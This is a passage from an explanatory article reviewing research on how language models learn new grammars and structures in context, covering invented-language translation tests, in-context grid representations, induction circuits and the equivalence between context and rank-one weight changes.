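A context-free grammar is a set of replacement rules for building sentences. A typical rule lets the reader replace the symbol S, for "sentence", with a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Other rules replace those phrases with smaller ones until only words are left. A synchronous context-free grammar does this for two languages at once. Each rule has a replacement for each language, and anyone who applies the rule applies it on both sides. Petty and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny grammar of English and Japanese, in which NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and VB for verb:

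| Symbol | English replacement | Japanese replacement |
|---|---|---|
| S | NP VP | NP VP |
| VP | VB NP | NP VB |
| NP | I | watashi wa |
| NP | the box | hako wo |
| VB | open | akemasu |

Starting from S, five replacements produce a sentence and its translation:

| Symbol replaced | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | S | S |
| S | NP VP | NP VP |
| NP | I VP | watashi wa VP |
| VP | I VB NP | watashi wa NP VB |
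| VB | I open NP | watashi wa NP akemasu |
| NP | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

The two sides differ in order only in the VP rule, which puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. To translate an English sentence, a reader works out which rules would build it and then applies the same rules on the Japanese side. (This grammar also allows "the box open I", because it doesn't separate subjects from objects. The grammars in the experiment do.)

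The experiment used made-up words. In one sample prompt, the model has to translate *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. According to the word entries, *sirlob* and *livhuj* are names that become *zatpuj* and *vacfaq*, and *rofxew* is a verb that becomes *tuvrol*. The source language puts the subject first and the object last, while the target language does the opposite, so the correct answer is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. A model that replaced each word in turn would write *zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq*, which makes Livhuj the subject and Sirlob the object.

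### What GPT-5 could and couldn't do

The grammars had from 25 to nearly 10,000 rules, and the sentences had from 3 to 50 words. The longer ones contained clauses nested inside other clauses. Petty and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and three small models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right translation exactly, and they also calculated chrF++ for comparison. In the main experiment the target language put its verbs last, as Japanese does:

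| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exact | GPT-5-mini, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 99.8 | 98% | 99.7 |
| 117 | 98% | 99.8 | 95% | 99.4 |
| 837 | 91% | 99.2 | 58% | 94.0 |
| 4,037 | 75% | 97.0 | 8% | 65.3 |
| 6,037 | 69% | 95.2 | 3% | 49.5 |
| 8,037 | 49% | 90.9 | 1% | 44.3 |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, never got more than 5% exactly right, and the Gemma models got none right. Longer sentences were harder too. Across all grammar sizes, GPT-5 scored 95% on sentences of five or six words and 73% on sentences of about 36.

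Most of the rules in the larger grammars were probably vocabulary. The 57-rule grammar in the sample prompt has 26 rules of sentence structure and 31 entries for individual words. The other sizes in the main experiment are all 37 plus a round number (40, 80, 800, 4,000 and so on), as we would expect if the researchers kept a fixed core and added more words. GPT-5 could therefore apply a couple of dozen unfamiliar rules almost perfectly, but had trouble using them with a dictionary of thousands of words.

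The scores at any one grammar size are rough. When the researchers ran nearly the same test again as part of a separate experiment on word order, GPT-5 got 21% right with about 8,000 rules, compared with 49% in the first test. In both tests, accuracy fell as the grammar got larger.

The word-order experiment compared three target languages. One put the subject first and the verb second, one put the verb last, and one put the object first and the subject last. Fewer than 1% of the world's languages use the object-first order, among them Hixkaryana in Brazil. GPT-5 did about equally well with all three, scoring 47%, 53% and 46% respectively with about 4,000 rules. The smaller models could not reorder words reliably. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5-nano scored 89% when the source and target languages had the same order and 12% when the target put its verbs last, though it still found all the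 right words 80% of the time.

By contrast, Chihiro Taguchi and Richard Sproat found in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* that models handled common grammatical patterns better than rare ones. They asked models to rewrite 45 English sentences to fit each of nine invented grammars, one feature at a time. In a verb-first grammar, for example, "the cat caught the fish" should become "caught the cat the fish". The two studies may disagree because Petty and colleagues wrote out every rule, while Taguchi and Sproat specified a grammar by naming its features, such as "ergative" case, so a model had to know from training what each name meant.

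GPT-5 did much worse when verbs had to agree with their subjects. In one invented language, for example, the verb *tor* becomes *torik* after "I" and *toron* after "they". When neither language had agreement, GPT-5 scored nearly 100% with 25 rules and 73% with 10,000. When either language had agreement, it scored between 25% and 47% at every grammar size. The test itself may have caused some of this drop. On the four smallest grammars, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had the same scores, to a tenth of a percentage point, whenever only one of the two languages had agreement. Models of such different strength would not normally get the same number of sentences wrong, so some sentences may have had more than one good translation or a wrong answer in the key.

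Changing the alphabet of the target language also lowered the scores. With a grammar of about 4,000 rules, GPT-5 got 55% right in Latin letters, 44% in Cyrillic and 38% in Hebrew. When the Hebrew words included the small marks that stand for vowels, every model scored zero with every grammar. Petty and colleagues think this is because models tend to produce strings of characters that were common in training. But GPT-5 scored nearly 100% on Hebrew without the marks when the grammar was small, so the zeros could have a mechanical cause, such as the order in which a computer stores the marks on a letter.

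### The three main errors, and why overlap scores hid them

GPT-5's main errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language (like translating "cat" into French as *chien*), leaving a source-language word untranslated, and dropping a word. In the tests with other alphabets, it also invented words. All of these are mistakes with individual words, which fits the idea that the long dictionary was the problem.

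Mistakes like these barely affect an overlap score, especially in a long sentence. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5's answers scored 91 on chrF++ even though fewer than half were correct. The wrong answer in the *sirlob* example has the right three words in the wrong order, which reverses who did what to whom, yet the chrF formula gives it 65. The gap between chrF++ and exact accuracy also tended to grow as the task got harder.

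This should lower confidence in the Kalamang results somewhat, because a score in the fifties could hide many small errors.

The experiment is a strong test of whether a model can follow stated rules, which GPT-5 clearly can, but a weak test of whether a model can learn a new concept. Nothing connects *rofxew* to any kind of action, so a model can translate it without knowing what it means. Each word has exactly one counterpart in the other language, so the experiment has no cases like the Kalamang *se*. The rules are about nouns, verbs, subjects and objects, which linguists discuss at length in the models' training data.

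### Rules that go against the habits of English

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented rules in ordinary English instead of formal notation. The title refers to a well-known criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots", which stitch together sequences of words according to how often they occurred in training. The researchers tested a strong version of this idea, that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model does. Their rules require answers that are very unlikely as text and make sense only as a response to the instructions.

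They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 without the usual training to follow instructions, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning before its answer. Each produced fifty answers for each rule, with no examples to imitate. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated passages.

One group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as *qw*. In one version, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models just repeated what was in the prompt, the two stories would contain similar numbers of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical answer, the listed pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs when the prompt only mentioned them and 57%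 when it asked the model to use them. OLMo and Qwen3 with reasoning showed the same pattern. Llama hardly used the pairs in either case.

Another group asked models to add an irrelevant verb after every main verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*, so that "she opened the door" might become "she opened swimqw the door". At first the models tended to add verbs close in meaning to the main verb. When the instructions stressed that the extra verb must be unrelated, all five models chose less similar verbs but marked fewer of them correctly. Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings, so following the instruction meant going against a strong tendency.

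The translation tasks are the most demanding. In one, a sentence passes between two invented systems that use the same endings for different tenses:

| Tense | Ending in the source system | Ending in the target system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

A model that copies *-qw* unchanged turns the past into the future. The full task combines about fifteen such requirements, including word order and a metaphor that links time with family relationships. A harder task has about seventeen, and its answers consist mostly of digits and punctuation that appear nowhere in the prompt. The prompt spells out "two", for example, where the answer needs "2". The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average the rate of exact answers with a measure of closeness to the correct one:

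| Model | Letters task | Digits task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Zimmerman and colleagues advise against relying on the exact values, but the differences on the digits task are large. On another measure, where 1 means a perfect match, the typical answer from Qwen3 with reasoning scored 0.65, while the next best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.06. Qwen3 has the same weights with and without reasoning, so its advantage came from the working it adds to its context before answering.

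A model can't get the digits task right by copying, because the prompt doesn't contain the symbols, or by relying on familiar sequences of words, because the answer doesn't look like ordinary text. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes gave exactly the right answer, so it must have kept track of relationships such as possession and past tense while changing everything that expressed them. A few exact answers are enough to refute the strong claim, even though most attempts failed and all these models are now old.

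But every model had already learned the concepts of past tense, possession and mother in training, and the rules only gave it new ways to write them. The researchers don't claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding.

### French and Latin in disguise

A formal grammar gives exact replacement rules, while a grammar book explains a language in prose. To test prose explanations, Marmonier and colleagues encoded French and Latin to create languages that no model had seen. Each code consistently replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, so regular endings stay regular. For some of the French material, they also reversed the order of the letters, which turns suffixes into prefixes and puts the last word first. They used a new code for each of 1,400 test items and adapted Wikipedia's descriptions of French and Latin grammar to match.

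The test model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It always had dictionary entries for the words it needed. In one condition it also had the example translations from the relevant grammar passages, and in another it had the full passages, with both explanations and examples. Comparing the two conditions shows what the explanations added. Most of the test words appeared nowhere in the passages, so the model usually had to apply a rule to a new word. The figures are percentages of exactly correct translations into the disguised language, with step-by-step reasoning:

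| What the translation required | Dictionary only | With examples | With full passages | With full passages, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural noun, masculine adjective | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural noun, feminine adjective | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb form | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb form and plural noun | 0 | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Latin verb, subject and object endings | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

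Before any further training, the explanations raised accuracy on plurals from 15% to 66%, which is strong evidence that the model used them. Aycock and colleagues found almost no such gain with Kalamang, but their model was given a whole book, while this one was given only the passages it needed. The gain disappeared quickly when a translation took several steps. French dictionaries list adjectives in the masculine singular, so a feminine plural requires two changes instead of one, and accuracy fell from 31% to 3%.

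The last column shows the effect of further training on worked solutions for the French-based languages, each with a new code. Accuracy rose greatly, but the model still depended on the explanations. It averaged 63% across all the tasks with the full passages and 1.4% with only the examples. The Latin-based languages, which the researchers had left out of the training, did not improve, and their scores for translation into English fell from about 10% to 1%.

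Every language in this training was based on French grammar. The model may have learned to recognise disguised French rules, which would help it with new French-based languages but not with Latin. Marmonier and colleagues suggest training on more varied languages and using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

### Rewarding a model for using the material

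A study from June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, did both. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on seven rarely written languages from published grammar books and four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Each prompt contained a short description of the language, two dictionary entries per word, a few similar sentences with translations, and two grammar passages where a grammar was available. It ended with an instruction to reason step by step and translate a sentence.

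For each prompt the model wrote several answers, and a program scored each translation with chrF, divided by 100 to give a reward r between 0 and 1. The training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3 and their standard deviation is about 0.07, so A is −1.4 for the worst answer, 0 for the middle two and 1.4 for the best. Training adjusts the weights to make answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. The reward depends only on the final translation, so the model can develop any way of using the dictionary and the examples that improves it.

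For comparison, the researchers gave copies of the same models supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference translations directly. They then tested everything on five languages that were not in the training, translating from English with the same kind of prompt. These are the chrF scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Language | No further training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
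|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Dinka | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Wolof | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Guarani | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Kachin | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Llama showed the same pattern. On the Romansh varieties used in training, the supervised version of Qwen3 scored 0.60 and the reinforcement-learning version scored 0.52. Without the dictionary, examples or grammar in the prompt, the supervised version still scored 0.46, while the reinforcement-learning version fell to 0.30. The supervised version had evidently stored a good deal of Romansh in its weights. This didn't help it with Dinka, and it seems to have made the model worse at using the material in its prompt.

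Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changed the model's weights so that it made better use of the material in its context. When the researchers removed the dictionary, examples and grammar from the prompts for the five new languages, the reinforcement-learning model averaged 0.12, slightly below the 0.13 of the model with no further training. So the extra training, which contained no Dinka or Kachin, had not taught it either language. It outscored the other model only when the prompt included the material.

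A score of 0.27 is still poor, and the reward is crude. Because chrF is based on matching letters, the model may have learned partly to fill its answers with likely-looking strings from the prompt, and no human judges checked the translations. Some translations into English did improve meaningfully, however. For a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the supervised model wrote that Rustam wanted to wash his hands, while the reinforcement-learning model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

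The training mostly made the model better at looking up words and imitating sentences, which falls short of learning to read a grammar. The researchers repeated the training and testing with one kind of material missing each time. For translation into Kalamang, the score was 0.35 with all the materials, 0.26 without the dictionary, 0.27 without the example sentences and 0.33 without the grammar passages. The reward also favours looking up words and imitating sentences, since a correct word matches many more letters than a correct ending does. A reward that required exact answers about grammar might teach something closer to what the French-based training did, perhaps with wider reach if the languages were varied enough.

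A model frozen after this kind of training is still learning in context when it works with an unfamiliar language. Because training can improve the ability to learn from context, a poor result from one frozen model is weak evidence about what another could do with the same book. The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to five languages from families outside the training, but all of them have nouns, verbs and most of the other categories that languages share. The failure on Latin shows that an improvement on one type of grammar does not always extend even to another well-known one.

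## Giving familiar words a new structure in context

While the invented languages attached new words to old concepts, other experiments give familiar words new relations to one another. The researchers then check whether these relations appear in the model's hidden representations.

These experiments draw on conceptual role semantics, the philosophical view that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words and the inferences people draw with it. If that is right, a text that gives "apple" entirely new relations gives it a new meaning within that text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a small test of this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*.

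### Words on a hidden grid

The researchers took sixteen common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "opera", and placed them at random on a 4-by-4 grid. Two words are neighbours if one is directly above, below or beside the other. A program started at one word and repeatedly moved to a random neighbour, writing down each word it reached. This produced a text like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", of up to 1,400 words. The model's only input is this text, which never mentions a grid.

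The model's accuracy after each word is the total probability it gives to that word's neighbours. If "apple" is in a corner and its neighbours are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the model's accuracy there is 0.8.

The main model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Its accuracy improved slowly at first, then much faster once the context passed a certain length. For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the hidden representations at a given layer over the latest fifty words of the walk, which gave a list of 4,096 numbers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out, to plot the sixteen lists in two dimensions. With a long enough context, the points in a late layer formed a recognisable grid, with each word next to its neighbours.

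The old meanings were still visible in earlier layers. In a version where the words formed a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring by about layer 26, matching the structure given in the text.

Words that already have a strong order were harder to rearrange. Llama normally represents the days of the week as a circle from Monday to Sunday. When the researchers put the days on a ring in a shuffled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions. The model still predicted the next day in the sequence well after enough context.

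This is a modest test of learning new concepts, because a grid is a familiar idea and "the word between *bird* and *milk*" is a definable concept. But the walk is almost a pure example of Carey's placeholder structures, because the only thing that matters about a word in it is which words it sits next to. As with a child's memorised number list, having the structure is only a start. It is still unclear whether the grid inside Llama is more than a side effect of predicting the next word, and whether the model can use it for anything else.

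### Dirichlet energy

A picture can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the representations fit the grid. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. A_ij is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the averaged representation of word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations.

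Suppose the words form a line, apple–car–bird–water, and each representation is a single number instead of 4,096. Before the model reads any walk, the numbers might reflect the words' ordinary meanings, with the three natural things close together: apple 0, bird 1, water 2, car 3. After a long walk, they might match the words' order on the line: apple 0, car 1, bird 2, water 3.

| Neighbours on the line | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
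|---|---|---|
| apple and car | 9 | 1 |
| car and bird | 4 | 1 |
| bird and water | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 14 | 3 |
| Energy, E | 28 | 6 |

The energy is twice the sum because the formula counts apple–car and car–apple separately.

A model could also lower its energy by giving every word nearly the same representation, but those representations would contain no information about the line. To rule this out, researchers often divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, not just neighbours. In the example, that total is 40 both before and after, so the normalised energy falls from 0.70 to 0.15.

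In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions. They also tested whether the model was only repeating words that had followed the current word earlier. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it copied perfectly after seeing a word once, or after seeing it twice, and neither curve matched Llama's. This doesn't rule out copying that is unreliable at first and improves with repetition.

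### Copying as a rival explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, argued that copying was enough to explain the paper's results. An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied these circuits in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

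Suppose the walk contains "apple bird" near the beginning and reaches "apple" again much later. The circuit works as follows:

1. When the model first processes "bird", a previous-token head looks one place back and adds information about "apple" to the representation of "bird". That position now carries the information "bird, preceded by apple".
2. When the walk returns to "apple", an induction head searches for earlier positions that carry the information "preceded by apple", and finds "bird".
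3. The induction head copies "bird" forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to "bird" as the next word.

In a random walk on the grid, every word that followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying one of them always gives a valid answer. If "bird" followed "apple" at one point and "house" at another, the circuit can split the probability between them without needing a map of the grid.

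To find the heads that do this, Arditi fed Llama random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once, and scored all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the positions described above. Arditi then ablated chosen heads, setting their output to zero to see what the model could no longer do. Without ablation, accuracy reached about 0.90 after about a thousand words.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
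|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads of other kinds | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Guessing evenly among the sixteen words would score about 0.20, so removing the previous-token heads destroyed most of the ability. Without those heads, accuracy also stopped improving with more context, whereas it still rose slowly when the induction heads were removed.

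Removing 32 previous-token heads broke up Llama's map of the grid, but removing 32 induction heads left it intact, even though accuracy fell by more than half. Llama could therefore have a good map and still do badly at the task, which is evidence against the idea that the map produces the predictions.

Arditi explains the grid as a by-product of the circuit's first step. Each time "apple" occurs, a previous-token head mixes in some of the word before it, which is always one of its neighbours. Averaged over many occurrences, the representation of "apple" becomes a blend of "apple" and its neighbours, and words whose blends overlap end up close together. To test this, Arditi gave each of the sixteen words a list of 4,096 random numbers and added to each list the average of its neighbours' lists. The picture showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it.

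The four-word line shows why. Give each word its own unrelated direction, so that any two words are at a squared distance of 2. Then add to each word the average of its neighbours:

| Pair | Steps apart on the line | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple and car | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| car and bird | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| bird and water | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| apple and bird | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
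| car and water | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| apple and water | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The distances now increase with the number of steps, and the normalised energy has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18. One round of mixing has arranged the words in order without any process that could be called working out the structure.

Arditi also found traces of mixing in Llama itself. When "math" came after "plane" or "egg", its representation tended to lie between its usual position and that of the preceding word.

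The explanation has gaps, most of which Arditi points out. Real attention heads transform the information they move, while the toy model only adds it. Previous-token heads already work at the start of the text, so mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words. The experiments also cover only one task, in which copying is enough. Researchers who reuse the task have started to allow for copying. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) marks, alongside its results, the point at which copying becomes possible.

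There is also some evidence that the map affects predictions. Park and colleagues shifted the representation of the current word along the two main directions until it matched that of another word on the grid. Llama's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. But an induction head searches the context for earlier uses of the current word, so making "apple" resemble "egg" might simply have led it to look up what followed "egg".

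Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms are at work. They gave Llama a text that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, both using the same sixteen words. When the mixture was even, the representations contained both structures in separate sets of directions. The researchers would have expected copying to blend the two. When they replaced the last word's representation with one from a run on the other graph, the model's predictions switched to that graph, including for pairs of words that had never been neighbours in the text it was reading.

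The second finding is weaker than it looks. The replacement came from a run in which the model had read the other graph, so it may have carried over words that the induction circuit had already copied there. Their version of the normalised energy also rose slightly for the ring, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the context got longer, although a better map should lower it. Copying clearly explains most of the model's performance on the original task, but we don't yet know whether the map contributes.

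### Using the map for something else

A better test uses a task that copying can't solve. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) ran such a test on four open models: Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The hidden layouts were 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. The models' representations generally came to match the hidden layout, as Llama's had.

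First the researchers made a small change to the original task. In one version, the walk began the model's own answer, which it only had to continue. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word. The models did well in the first version and struggled in the second, although the map was at least as good in the second. This fits the copying explanation, because an induction circuit looks up whatever comes last in the text. In the second version, formatting tokens follow the walk, so its last word is no longer the last thing in the text.

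In the main experiment, the model also sees pairs of words after the walk that illustrate a rule for moving on the grid. A one-step rule pairs each word with the word directly below it, and a two-step rule pairs it with the word two places below. The model then gets a new word and has to complete the pair. With the two-step rule, the answer never directly follows the given word in the walk, so the model can't find it by copying the next word.

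All four models did poorly. Their best results on the grids were about 40%, on the 4-by-4 grid, for both rules. Part of even that score could come from shortcuts. With a one-step rule, the right answer is always a neighbour of the given word, so a model could pick any word that had been next to it in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculated what this guess would score:

| Layout | Guessing a neighbour, one-step rule |
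|---|---|
| Line of 16 words | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 words | 52.1% |
| 4-by-4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5-by-5 grid | 31.2% |

An accuracy of 40% on the 4-by-4 grid is therefore not much better than guessing. A different shortcut works for the two-step rule. Only eight words on a 4-by-4 grid have another word two places below them, and the prompt gave six of these pairs as examples. Those pairs and the word in the question use up thirteen of the sixteen words, so a model that picked at random from the other three would be right a third of the time.

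To check whether the models had failed because they couldn't work out the rule from the examples, Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates in the prompt and left the rest of the task unchanged. Accuracy rose substantially, and on the 4-by-4 grid some models scored above 75% with both rules. So at least some of them could work out the rule when the layout was written out in the prompt. But they couldn't apply it to a layout they had only inferred from the walk, even though that layout was present in their representations.

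The researchers describe such representations as "inert". When the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, where the model needed the map, their representations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk.

### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a model could describe the grid in words and then read the description back, which might avoid the problem of an unused hidden map. Each model read a walk of 1,500 words or, when the words were arranged in a line, 1,500 pairs of adjacent words.

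They generally did better than the open models, and some did reasonably well with the one-step and two-step rules on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. When the prompt gave the coordinates in words, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. The researchers also asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk, and accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. The models usually passed this lenient test, but not always. Telling them the size of the grid helped with the original task, but they still made mistakes.

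GPT-5 did well with short invented grammars that the prompt stated in full, so its failure on the grids suggests that the hard part is finding a structure that the prompt doesn't state. But all four models date from 2025, and a current model that can write and run code would probably do much better, because a short program can recover a grid from a list of neighbouring words.

### Worked examples from other grids

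In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a way to get models to make more use of the map without changing any weights. They used the two-step rule with newer models, including three sizes of Qwen3 and models from the Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. Before the real question, the prompt contained up to 32 worked examples, each with its own walk, pairs of words and correct answer. The words were all names of fruits, and each example arranged them in a new random way, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one example to the next.

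The examples improved accuracy for all three Qwen3 models and all five layouts that the researchers tried, though the gains shrank as the number of examples increased. They helped even when their layouts differed from the one in the question. Lepori and colleagues had found little benefit in a similar test with three examples, but their examples all used the same arrangement of words.

Matsutani and colleagues then looked for the cause. They trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts from the hidden representations which words are neighbours. The probe did equally well with no worked examples and with 32, and the normalised energy of the words in the walk hardly changed either. The examples therefore seem to have made the model use its map more, though they didn't improve the map. Erasing the few directions in which the probe had found the map lowered the model's probability for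 the right answer more than erasing random directions did, and this difference was larger with worked examples. With worked examples, the model also attended relatively more to the walk, and its representations of the words in the rule's example pairs fitted the grid more closely.

The researchers say the gain had other causes too, including eliminating words already used in the pairs. The result still shows that a frozen model can hold a structure it mostly doesn't use, and that more context can lead it to use that structure more.

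### Stating the new order as a rule

The obvious alternative to a random walk is to tell the model the new structure. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave models a sentence saying that the only valid order of the days was, for example, one that began with Wednesday and then Monday. They tested eight models, from about two billion to 31 billion weights, and measured whether the distances between the days in the hidden representations matched the new order or the ordinary week. Their score is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the distances follow an order exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, averaged over ten shuffled orders:

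| Words | Match with the new order | Match with the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Months | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Hours on a clock | 0.82 | −0.05 |

The familiar order of the week, which had still occupied the two main directions in the experiment by Park and colleagues, had almost disappeared. The model also used the new order. When David and Fomin replaced its representation of one day with that of another, it answered with the day that came next after the replacement in the new order. When the context stated that the days formed a family tree, their representations formed a tree arranged by depth instead of a ring. The method also worked with meaningless tokens, for which the model had no earlier order to rearrange.

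Small models behaved differently. Qwen 3.5 with nine billion weights kept the ordinary week, and Llama 3.1 with eight billion didn't form the new order. Park and colleagues used the same size of Llama for their shuffled week, so model size may explain part of the difference between the two studies. David and Fomin also measured the representations at the end of the prompt, after the model had read the new rule and the question. They still found the usual order at the day's own token.

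This is closer to concept revision than anything in the translation experiments, because the model has to answer by a new order instead of one it knows well. But the revision is shallow. The rule changes which day follows which, but not other facts about the days, such as that many people go back to work on Monday. "Next" also keeps its old meaning, and rings and trees are standard structures that appear throughout the training data.

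### A context as a temporary change to the weights

All these experiments leave the weights unchanged. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, for any single token, a context has exactly the same effect as a particular change to the weights with the context left out. This is a reason to doubt that frozen models are, by definition, unable to learn new concepts.

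Each layer of a language model has two main steps. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one and produces a list of numbers. A small network then multiplies this list by a weight matrix W and processes the result further. Let a be the list that attention produces for the current token without the context, and a′ the list it produces with the context. With the context, the model computes Wa′. We want a change ΔW that gives the same result from a alone:

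(W + ΔW) a = W a′

This simple choice works:

ΔW = W(a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². Adding Wa then gives Wa′.

Suppose each list has two numbers, W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), a is (1, 0), and the context changes a to a′ = (1, 3). The model then computes Wa′ = (2, 3). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), so the changed matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (3, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the original a also gives (2, 3), without any context.

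ΔW has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, and it is the smallest change that satisfies the equation. Researchers have used similar rank-one changes to edit single facts stored in a model. The computer never makes this change when it runs the model. It calculates with W and the context, which gives the same answer as making the change would. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to a full stack of layers and checked it on a ten-layer model, where the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

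For each token, a frozen model with a document in its context computes what a model with different weights would compute without the document. If the second model could have a concept, it's hard to see why fixed weights alone should prevent the first from learning it.

This result doesn't show that the model can learn any particular concept. The required change depends on the current token. In the example, a different token with a = (0, 1) gets the same result from the changed matrix as from the original one. If the context affects that token too, it needs a different change. In general, no single fixed change reproduces a context exactly, so the context isn't equivalent to one retrained model that could answer every question. Dherin and colleagues found a single change that approximates a context fairly well, but they tested it on a one-layer model that fitted straight-line formulas to data.

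They also compared the implied changes with the changes from real training on the same examples, again using a model trained on regression. Both reduced errors in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence that putting examples in the context can substitute for training on them, but only for a kind of problem the model had already trained on.

A more serious limit is that ΔW depends on W. The formula contains only W and the lists that attention produces, and these depend only on the trained weights and the text. Training can in principle move the weights anywhere, but a context can only make the changes that the existing weights allow, so the formula does not answer Fodor's worry.

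The equivalence also holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. An untrained model given a grammar of Kalamang undergoes an implied weight change, as a trained one does, but it learns nothing from the grammar.

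## Models trained on old text learning later ideas

The invented languages used familiar kinds of grammar, and the hidden grids were also a familiar structure. If a model has trained on much of the web, its training data probably already covered most of the concepts an experimenter could test. Developers can get around this with vintage models, which they train only on text written before a chosen date. Any idea people had after that date should be new to the model, including ideas that took scientists years to reach.

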